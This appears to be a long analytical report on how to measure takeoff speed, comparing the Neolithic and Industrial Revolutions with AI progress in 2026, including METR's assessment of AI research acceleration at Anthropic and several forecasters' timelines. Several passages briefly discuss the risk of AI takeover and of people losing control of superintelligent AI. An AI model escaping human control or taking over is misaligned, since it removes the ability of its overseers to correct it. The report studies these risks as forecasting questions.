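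Each ratio implies a value of b. Doubling times of 6,000 and 1,000 years imply about 2.6 around the start of farming, while those on either side of 1800 imply about 1.5, or 0.8 without the adjustment. Another AI Impacts page, *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), plots doubling time against output on logarithmic scales and finds the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend. It calls the analysis "very crude" and does not offer a considered view. Roodman found nineteenth-century growth surprisingly fast, at nearly twice the rate his fitted law predicts. The two results are compatible, because a factor of two is hard to see on a graph where doubling times run from thousands of years to about twenty.

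### How much of the result is guesswork

The farming exception rests on very weak numbers. De Long put output per head at $93 in 10,000 BCE and $113 in 3000 BCE, so nearly all the growth in the series is population growth. The doubling after 4000 BCE is essentially Kremer's estimate that the world's population grew from 7 million to 14 million. De Long noted that most authorities give similar figures for early populations, but that this does not mean the figures are correct, "just that they are the same".

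Small errors in the output estimates would change which doubling is the exception to the rule. In the series, output is $0.43 billion in 8000 BCE and $0.77 billion in 4000 BCE. If the earlier figure were 11 per cent lower, output would have doubled over those 4,000 years, and the doubling from 4000 to 3000 BCE would satisfy the rule. The population estimates for that era are uncertain by about 100 per cent. One authority, Blaxter, put the population in 5000 BCE at about eight times the usual figure. If that is right, most of the early growth had already happened by then.

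With the lower figure for 8000 BCE, the rule would still be broken, but by the doubling that began around 5000 BCE. The fast verdict depends on output having been almost flat before farming, which seems likely but has little direct evidence. Kremer and De Long used figures from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, including 3.34 million people in 25,000 BCE. Hanson distrusted these and used a later estimate of about half a million people between 1 million BCE and 500,000 BCE. Roodman multiplied the area and population density behind that estimate and got 9.65 million. With that many people so early, the population would have shrunk by more than half before farming began.

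In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano accepted that zero growth before farming, rather than small growth, would undermine the case for continuous acceleration, but he thought growth was small. The rule can't settle the question, because the start of farming would count as fast either way.

### Whose window, and when it closed

The rule about changing the outcome is the hardest to apply to the past. A community that lived mainly on wild food could abandon its gardens and survive, but not once farming had allowed its population to grow well beyond what wild food could support. In eastern North America people grew small amounts of food for about 3,900 years before maize took over, so they may have had that long to turn back. In southwest Asia the chance to turn back would have ended when the population outgrew the wild food supply, which can't be dated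 from counts of charred ears.

For the Industrial Revolution, the date by which it was too late to change the outcome depends on whose choices we consider. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo suggests that in about 1000 CE it was still unclear whether western or eastern peoples, or neither, would come to dominate the world, and that by 1700 it was fairly clear. On that view, the peoples whom Europe subdued had lost their chance to prevent this sixty years before the usual start date of the Industrial Revolution. Within Britain there is no obvious date, since few people were trying to stop industrialization as a whole.

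In the invented AI history, the window lasts seven years if it opens with mass use in 2022 and closes when superintelligence arrives in 2029. It lasts one year if governments will act only after AI research is automated. If people can still control superintelligent AI, the window does not close in 2029. This rule comes closest to what people worried about AI want to know, but applying it requires knowing whether and when people would lose control, which is what they disagree about most.

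### Calendar time and scaled time

Another way to compare transitions is to divide the length of each by the doubling time of the economy before it, which gives a scaled duration:

| Transition | 10% to 90% time | Doubling time before it | Scaled duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 2,400 years | 224,000 years | 0.01 doublings |
| Industry, against Hanson's farming mode | 430 years | 909 years | 0.5 doublings |
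| Industry, against Roodman's output series for 1500–1700 | 430 years | 370 years | 1.2 doublings |
| AI, in the invented history | 14 years | 19 years | 0.7 doublings |

In scaled time, the AI transition is about seventy times slower than the transition to farming and about as fast as the transition to industry. It would have to last about 9 years to match industry on Hanson's figures, and about 11 weeks to match farming.

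Logarithmic graphs of history scale time in a similar way. Roodman plotted world output against the number of years remaining until 2050, with both on logarithmic scales, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrank to "gentle undulations". On such a graph, the period from 3,000 to 300 years before 2050 takes up as much room as the period from 300 to 30. The graph is useful for finding a single pattern across all of history, but it is a poor way to judge how sudden a change was for the people who lived through it, because it gives the last three decades before 2050 more room than the thousands of years before them.

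A reader who replied to Kokotajlo's essay rescaled the approach to industrialization to a modern pace. In this scenario, American output would double in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then again in 7. A cautious observer would not conclude that growth had entered a new phase until the end of the 7-year doubling, though things would have become strange before then. Kokotajlo agreed that this was plausible and added that for the first five of those seven years, respectable economists could still attribute the growth to noise and recovery from a slump.

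Scaled time is useful for comparing the shapes of transitions, but it is only as reliable as the estimates of earlier growth rates. Calendar time is the better guide to whether people have time to respond, because people's lives and many of their institutions do not speed up with output. About forty generations lived through the thousand years of strongest selection on wheat and barley, and none of them had to change much. Someone who is 30 when a 14-year AI transition begins would be 44 when it ends and might need a new occupation twice. The main argument against calendar time is that AI might also speed up the response, by helping people write laws or test systems, though how much is an empirical question.

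### The leading place and the whole world

The same reader compared population figures from the Maddison Project, a database of historical economic estimates, with the usual world figures. They give these doubling times:

| Period | United Kingdom | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | about 520 years | about 650 | about 730 |
| 1500–1700 | about 175 | about 540 | about 380 |
| 1700–1820 | about 90 | about 255 | about 170 |

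By the second period, the growth rate had tripled in the United Kingdom, doubled in the world as a whole, and hardly changed in Spain. Someone watching the United Kingdom could have noticed something unusual earlier than someone watching the world. The doubling rule gives the same verdict for all three, since no doubling time is more than three times the next.

It is hard to identify the leader while a takeoff is still unfolding. In 1500, Spain would have been a reasonable guess because of its new American empire. In 1700, the most industrial county in England was Norfolk, whose textile trade later collapsed. Historians look at Lancashire and Yorkshire because they know those counties went on to industrialize.

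Leading activities are as hard to pick as leading places. Hanson suggested that a new growth mode should exist on a small scale, already growing at the new pace, long before total output speeds up. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. But he also wrote that many things inside an economy grow much faster than the whole, and that they almost always slow down as they run into its limits. Dating a revolution from each of them would produce a new one every few years.

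For AI, the gap between the leader and the world as a whole could be wide. Christiano described an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. By the time it is a tenth of the total, it adds about 5 percentage points to yearly growth, and a year or two later about 10. The automated sector grows at the same rate throughout, but world growth goes from ordinary to unprecedented within a few years. In the invented history, the leading laboratory has superintelligence in 2029, six years before AI does half of the world's cognitive work. An accurate study of the laboratory would therefore report a different takeoff speed from an accurate study of the world's workplaces.

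### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

One way to sort these disagreements is to ask whether a complete and accurate record of what happened would settle them. If both sides had that record and still disagreed about whether the change was fast, their dispute would be over words rather than facts.

Much of the argument over "slow" takeoff fails this test. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the LessWrong writer Raemon complained that seven years after the word caught on, people still used it for takeoffs that might take less calendar time than "fast" ones. Policymakers who hear "slow" may conclude that they have plenty of time. Raemon preferred "smooth" and "sharp". A commenter who took "fast" to describe the slope of the curve wanted separate terms for how steep the rise is and how soon it begins. Separate terms would help because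 a late, steep takeoff and an early, gentle one call for different preparations.

The choices between the 1-year and the 28-year takeoff in the invented history, and between calendar and scaled time, are also about how to use words. Much of the old quarrel over whether "Industrial Revolution" is a misnomer is about words too, since people who accept the same growth figures can disagree about how sudden a revolution has to be. Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement over whether a slow takeoff brings large effects "sooner" is partly about words, since the answer depends on the date they count from.

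Other disputes are about facts that evidence could settle. Domestication would have taken about 20 harvests at the rate Hillman and Davies measured, and about 3,700 at the rate Allaby and colleagues inferred for barley. Choosing different markers cannot explain a difference that large. Whether English productivity was growing before 1600 and whether the world's population was nearly flat before farming are also factual questions.

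Commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman found it quite plausible that past growth had come in episodes, but pointed out that this need not make an explosion of growth less likely. In Hanson's episodic model, the next growth mode would double output in days or weeks, and the mode after that could follow within days.

The choice of yardstick often includes a hidden factual claim. Christiano's rule is a useful guide to danger only if output accelerates before people lose the ability to change course, and Kokotajlo thinks they may well lose it first. The invented history fits Kokotajlo's view, since output doesn't double within a single year until eleven years after superintelligence arrives. In a history that fit Christiano's view, AI would already be transforming factories and offices before 2029, and the 1-year takeoff would follow several years of obvious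 upheaval.

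## Whether an AI takeoff had begun by the end of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, one leading company was improving its AI models about twice as fast as it had a year or two earlier, but as of July, American productivity was still growing at its usual pace. Whether a takeoff had begun depended on whether it was measured by AI progress or by productivity. Several well-informed people argued that a takeoff was under way or close, but only one said outright that it had started. The others reported faster research or made forecasts for 2027.

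### Clark and the pace of discovery

Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 17 October 2026 he told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". In the lecture, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he used "singularity" to mean a time when AI makes science and technology advance so quickly that people struggle to keep up. He thought the evidence that this had begun became convincing in 2026.

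He judges by the pace of discovery in general. He said that for fifty years most countries have employed more and more researchers while getting less from each, and he expects AI to change that. AI systems had produced solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem. Biologists had used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find drug candidates, some of them already in trials. Anthropic's own researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

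Most of these examples are first appearances, like Watt's first engine for a cotton mill. They show that AI can do research at the frontier, but not that the rate of discovery has risen, and Clark told his audience to expect that rise "in the coming years". The code figure is a measure of quantity, but a poor one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code per engineer had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents increased the amount of code but not of finished software, because people still had to review the code.

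### METR's measurement of research at Anthropic

METR measured something narrower, how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment.

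The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

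METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80 per cent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's range, so the AI research speed-up could have been quite small or more than twofold.

Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers with full access might still have disagreed.

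The published graph includes some models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with the same pace before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI redraw the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, which is still an acceleration but a smaller one, also fits the data well.

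### How fast researchers would have to be working

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' work. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If the total rises from two units to four and training compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, triple its old rate. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of two to three times.

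Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times the progress requires four to nine times the labour. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra's rough final estimate is ten times the labour, equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast.

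Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. METR (2026) had warned, in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, that such surveys are weak evidence, partly because people struggle to judge how much AI helps them. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely. Cotra's tenfold figure comes from METR's estimate and a simple model of research, so its agreement with the staff's figure is some support for both. But the calculation assumes that experiments had no more computing power than the old trend would have given them.

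Anthropic had committed in advance to a threshold. Under its safety policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when the company's models improve twice as fast as their best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in a public document in August that progress had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". From the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.3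 to 3, so it is unclear whether the company had reached a factor of 2.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

The timing is the strongest challenge to METR's account of the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments, nostalgebraist points out that the industry's best scores also began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Companies train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024 but had one of similar size in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about a factor of two, and Anthropic's speedup might be the 2024 improvement arriving late.

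METR's own figures give this some support. When it included models from all developers, the measured acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. It also accepted that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its claim is about why progress was still fast a year later, and most of the evidence for that is redacted.

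Computing power is another possible explanation. METR found that faster growth in training compute was not a large part of the explanation, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks compute for experiments may well have been. In Cotra's model, software progress at 2.5 times the old rate needs about six times the labour, but only about three times if experiments have twice the computing power that the old trend would have given them.

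Epoch AI, a research group, found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have concentrated their training. Other work may not have sped up as much. This matters more for the economy than for AI research, which consists largely of programming.

A more direct test earlier in 2026 gave a less impressive result. According to The Decoder, METR had six AI models try to beat the record in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took a person about 16 hours. The AI models started from a highly optimized record set in March, by which time AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest. Each model could spend up to $10,000. Newer models might do better. In November, *AI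 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the research abilities of public models were rising quickly and getting harder to measure.

### How the forecasts moved during 2026

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published by a METR researcher in February, has eight adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. In the model, human researchers do only the tasks that AI can't, so if AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, people can put 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as much effort into the rest. That is 2 times when f is a half, 10 times at 90 per cent and 100 times at 99 per cent. The odds of automation, f ÷ (1 − f), grow as effective compute does, so f follows an S-shaped curve.

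The researcher put f at between 25 and 50 per cent in January 2026. His median date for f reaching 99 per cent was 2032, under deliberately conservative assumptions, such as that AI never does quite all of the work and gains nothing extra from better research taste. He still thought that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people slowed it.

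Cotra's tenfold speed-up for researchers would correspond to 90 per cent automation in this model. If automation starts at 50 per cent and effective compute keeps growing at its January rate of 13-fold a year, reaching 90 per cent takes between 1.3 and 3.6 years, so the earliest date is about April 2027. If Cotra's figure for November 2026 is right, automation was ahead of the model's fastest projection within ten months of the model's publication.

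The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They raised this figure to 75 per cent in July. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). METR's data now suggested to him that the length of task AI could do was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him.

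That second reason shows how much the forecast depended on judgement. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that nobody knew what length of task an AI would have to complete to count as an Automated Coder, or whether any length would be enough. The three forecasters turned instead to estimates of how much AI was speeding up software engineers and to AI companies' revenue. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

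METR's assessment had a much larger effect. Five days after it came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the AI research speed-up at 1.7 times in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In August the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

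They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds them up continue to grow exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's record of how many research tasks it has automated continues on trend | late 2027 |
| Speed-up gained for each point of benchmark progress keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
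| Tom Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can sustain an explosion | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are far from independent. Most rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data about its staff and tasks, so an error in how one company measures itself would affect nearly all of them. The February 2027 date becomes later if the model must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. A result so unlikely under the group's model is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model, particularly when METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. Lifland and colleagues could not reach a firm conclusion about where their model had gone wrong.

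By the group's own markers, the takeoff had not finished, and its most important step was still to come. The group described AI's contribution as five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, after finding in July that general progress was behind it. These findings are compatible because the first compares the speed-up from AI and the second compares an average of many measures. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

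### Christiano's forecast under his own rule

Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over in that year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). He was judging by what AI can do, in particular whether people could compete with it or control it.

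In 2018 he had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Whether his new forecast is fast under that definition depends on how long output takes to respond to superintelligence. The table shows two invented paths for yearly growth in world output. In both, growth is 3 per cent until superintelligence arrives in November 2027.

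| Path | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output responds at once | 3% | 100% | | | | Fast |
| Output takes three years to respond | 3% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 100% | Slow |

On the first path, output grows by about 13 per cent in the four years before it doubles. The takeoff would have counted as slow only if output had grown by 83 per cent in 2027. On the second path, output doubles between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030, so the takeoff counts as slow even though superintelligence arrived while growth was still ordinary.

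In 2018, Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought weaker AI would transform the economy before the strongest AI arrived. Neither path fits that expectation. If his one-in-three case comes true, the takeoff will be fast in the sense he cared about, whether or not the rule classifies it as fast. The remaining two-thirds of his probability still allows for the economy to change first.

### The economic record

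The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker is the most systematic search for a takeoff in economic statistics. The lab follows twelve US indicators that should rise if machines took over production. For each one, it fits a straight-line trend to data from about 1997 to 2019, allowing for the tendency of high years to follow high years. It then simulates likely values after 2019 if the indicator had levelled off at its 2010 trend value, and compares the latest year's average with them. An average at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. An average at or below the 20th counts as evidence against a transformation.

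On 1 July 2026 Stanford Digital Economy Lab had these results:

| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral (6) | Growth in output, productivity, output per hour and energy use; capital's share of what buyers pay for electronics, counted along the whole supply chain; the highest such share in any industry |
| Mild evidence (4) | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
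| Strong evidence (2) | Capital's share of national income; software and research as a share of business assets |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. Output growth was around its historical average, far below the roughly 19 per cent a year that Christiano's four-year doubling requires. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) listed seven indicators as neutral, three as mild and two as strong in May, and one had since moved up a category.

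The 2010 comparison has a large effect on these results. Suppose an indicator stood at 40 in 2010 and had been rising by half a point a year since 1997. At the same pace, it would reach 48 in 2026, well above a range centred on 40, and would count as evidence even though its trend had not changed. The lab chose this method because it wanted persistent trends to count. But both of its strong indicators are continuing long upward trends, so they are poor evidence that anything began in the 2020s. Chance alone would also put two or three of twelve independent, unchanged indicators above the 80th percentile. Six were above it in July, though several of them tend to move together.

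Averages can hide a sharp change in one group of workers, as they did with British regions. Using payroll data from 25,000 firms, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had shrunk by 3.8 per cent a year since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it had grown by 2 per cent a year in the least exposed. This age group made up only 7.4 per cent of the workers in the sample, and for workers of all ages the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was small. Economists disagree about whether AI is the cause, and some think remote work explains part of the change.

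AI companies' revenue grew much faster. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The doubling time fell from about seven months to four. Todd noted that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose, as in Mokyr's hypothetical economy. In November, Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing.

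### Which disagreements are about facts

The sceptics doubt different things. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, doubts recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will keep getting better at improving AI until its abilities take off. He made his case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published on the economist Noah Smith's blog on 27 September. This was before METR's assessment, so he could not take the new measurements into account.

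The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, by contrast, think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), they argue that it will reach the economy with "long and variable lags". They consider growth above 10 per cent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely, and 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. Steam took at least 80 years to have its largest effect on productivity, so they would expect ordinary economic statistics in 2026 whether or not a takeoff had begun by Clark's measure. At 5 per cent a year, output doubles in about 14 years, and Christiano's rule would not yield a result in that time.

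Clark, Moll and Imas could therefore agree about most of what happened in 2026 while giving different answers:

| Who | Yardstick | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | Pace of science and technology | Begun |
| METR | Rate at which Anthropic's models improve | About twice as fast, mostly because of AI |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Not yet, probably in 2027 |
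| Christiano, in Patel | Superintelligence | Not yet, about a one in three chance within a year |
| Moll and Imas | Growth of output | Abilities exploding, double-digit growth not soon |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Twelve US economic indicators | No decisive evidence |

Mowshowitz distinguishes six things that people may be timing when they talk about AI, including the arrival of a system with given abilities, an effect on the physical world, and the points at which people lose control of the outcome and drop out of AI research. A prediction that people will drop out of AI research in 2027 is consistent with a prediction that AI will have that physical effect in 2040.

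Moll and Imas's dispute with some people at AI companies is about facts, however, since both sides are forecasting output growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 per cent a year. The question about METR's 80 per cent is also factual, because a full record of Anthropic's experiments, computing power and staff's work would show whether AI or a late arrival of reasoning models caused most of the acceleration.

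METR's assessment provides little evidence on another factual question, which is what happens after AI takes over AI research. Davidson, the forecaster who measured takeoff by cognitive tasks, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that he had become much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power. He argued that a doubling of speed from extra labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power stops such gains from the start. Shortages could still limit progress later, and some software improvements may only work in much larger models.

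Tadepalli makes a related point about the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. The AI Futures Project treats this step as one more stage of research. Critics who expect it to take longer say AI would need data from fields outside AI research, which faster programming does not supply. METR's findings should not change either side's mind on this question, because METR measured only progress towards automating AI research.

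Some of the remaining gap may come from what people believed before they saw this evidence. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that the two groups stay far apart even when they have incentives to agree, and suggests that their starting beliefs are the reason. METR's assessment shifted the views of people who already took fast automation seriously, but much of the supporting evidence was hidden, so people who started out doubtful had less reason to shift theirs.

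## Milestones that would settle a claim about takeoff speed

People with very different views on takeoff speed can still agree in advance on what would prove one of them wrong. The disputes over dating the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions suggest what such an agreement needs.

Forecasters have to choose the milestones that mark the start and end of takeoff before they know when either will occur. Archaeologists can date the Neolithic Revolution to last a few decades or twelve thousand years, depending on which markers they choose, and forecasters who choose markers afterwards could make an AI takeoff look fast or slow in the same way.

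Outsiders have to be able to see the milestone when it happens. Childe inferred an upward kink in population by comparing skeletons thousands of years later, which is good enough for a historian but too late for a government.

Corrections to the data should not change whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow. Crafts, for example, cut the older estimate of British productivity growth in the early nineteenth century by more than four-fifths. Forecasters can guard against such revisions by naming the edition of the figures they will use to settle the question, and by setting the thresholds for "fast" and "slow" further apart than the likely error.

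A milestone also needs a stated place, because wool output grew at very different speeds in Yorkshire and in Britain as a whole during the same century. For AI, the place may be a company, a country or the world.

The hardest requirement to meet is that a milestone must be able to count against the person who proposes it. Christiano's theory of steady acceleration fails this requirement when he allows that chance could delay an industrial revolution by up to 1,000 years. Berg and Hudson's argument that productivity may stay low during a revolution also fails it.

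### Five clocks

A clock here means a measure of takeoff speed with a start marker, an end marker, a data source and a rule for calling the result fast or slow. One clock is not enough, because people disagree about which changes matter, and progress may be much faster in a laboratory than in an economy.

For AI capability, the best-known measure is METR's task length. A takeoff could be timed from when AI succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks that take a skilled person a working week (40 hours) to when it does the same for tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours). Kokotajlo thought in April that an Automated Coder would need the longer task length. The increase is 50-fold, or 5.6 doublings, which would take 23 months at the 4-month doubling time he inferred from METR's data. For that to happen within a year, AI would have to double its task length about every two months.

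The AI research speed-up could be timed from a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, when models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automation. The end marker could be an eightfold pace, with a reading at fourfold in between. If going from fourfold to eightfold takes less time than going from twofold to fourfold, progress is accelerating in the way that largely determines takeoff speed in the AI Futures Project's model. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up was 1.3 to 3, so markers only a factor of two apart could both fall within the error of a single measurement.

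Davidson timed takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily do, but the share that employers have actually handed over to AI is easier to check. The measure could be the time this share takes to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of a fixed list of American work tasks, weighted by the hours that people spent on each in 2025. If the rise follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, the total time can be estimated early, because the ratio of tasks handed over to tasks not handed over grows at a constant rate. If the share goes from 10 to 21 per cent in a year, the full change is on course to take about five years. If it goes from 10 to 12 per cent, the change is on course to take about twenty.

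Christiano's rule for world output already has markers and a threshold. It lacks only a named data source, such as the World Bank, and a cutoff date for revisions.

Measuring progress in physical technology needs the most work, because nobody publishes Cotra's measure, the years of ordinary progress made in each calendar year. A statistician could choose a list of fields, find a price or performance figure for each, and compare this year's improvement with the average of the past twenty years. If battery prices usually fall by 10 per cent a year and this year fall by 41 per cent, batteries have made five years of progress, because 0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59. Taking the median across fields would stop one boom from dominating the result, as cotton and iron dominated Hoffmann's index. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a century of technological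 progress within a decade, which suggests ten years of progress per calendar year as the end marker.

| Clock | Start marker | End marker | Fast | Slow | Data source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | 80% success on week-long tasks (new) | 80% success on year-long tasks (length from Kokotajlo) | Under 1 year (new) | Over 3 years (new) | An independent evaluator such as METR | Long tasks are scarce, and tests are tidier than real work |
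| AI research speed-up, leading company | Models improve 2 times as fast (Anthropic's policy) | 8 times as fast (new) | Under 1 year (new) | Over 3 years (new) | Outside assessors with access to the company | Separating AI's effect from other causes |
| Share of work done by AI, United States | 10% (convention for diffusion) | 90% (convention for diffusion) | Under 5 years (new) | Over 20 years (new) | Surveys of employers, with fixed task weights | People may check or redo AI's work |
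| World output | A four-year doubling (Christiano) | The first one-year doubling (Christiano) | No four-year doubling comes first (Christiano) | A four-year doubling comes first (Christiano) | World Bank | The answer may come too late to act on |
| Physical technology, world | 2 years of progress per year (new) | 10 years of progress per year (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | Under 2 years (new) | Over 5 years (new) | Published prices and performance in a fixed list of fields | The result depends on the list |

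The entries marked "new" are proposals without a published source. Readers can substitute other numbers, as long as they choose them before the data arrive.

### What an observer in Britain could have measured

Somebody in Britain in 1800 who wanted to apply the same clocks to machinery could not have used national output, because nobody produced regular estimates of it. There was not even a census until 1801. By 1821, three censuses would have shown population growth speeding up, which would have met Childe's test but is little evidence about machines.

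Prices would have been much more useful. A cloth merchant could have seen the price of printing cloth, relative to other goods, halve roughly every 19 years between the early 1780s and the late 1820s. Patents would have given an even earlier sign, since Berg and Hudson date the rise in patenting to about 40 years before the rise in productivity growth.

People at the time could also have counted steam engines and water wheels. Steam supplied about as much power as water in 1830 and nine times as much in 1870. If steam's share of their combined power followed a symmetrical S-shaped curve, it was about a tenth in 1790 and a sixth in 1800, and took 80 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. Someone who had kept count until 1830 would have known that the change was slow and half complete, and that most of its effect on national productivity was probably still to come.

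| Clock | What a Briton could have measured | Evidence of change by 1830 | Effect of later research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of machines | Price of cotton cloth | Clear | Cuenca argued that the price fell even faster |
| Pace of invention | Number of patents | Clear | The lag before productivity rose is uncertain |
| Share of work | Horsepower from steam and water | Halfway | The 1790 start is an inference from the curve |
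| National output | Nothing, except population from 1801 | None | Reversed the verdict on 1801–1830 |
| Technology across many industries | Output or prices in a chosen list | Depends on the list | The choice of industries is still in dispute |

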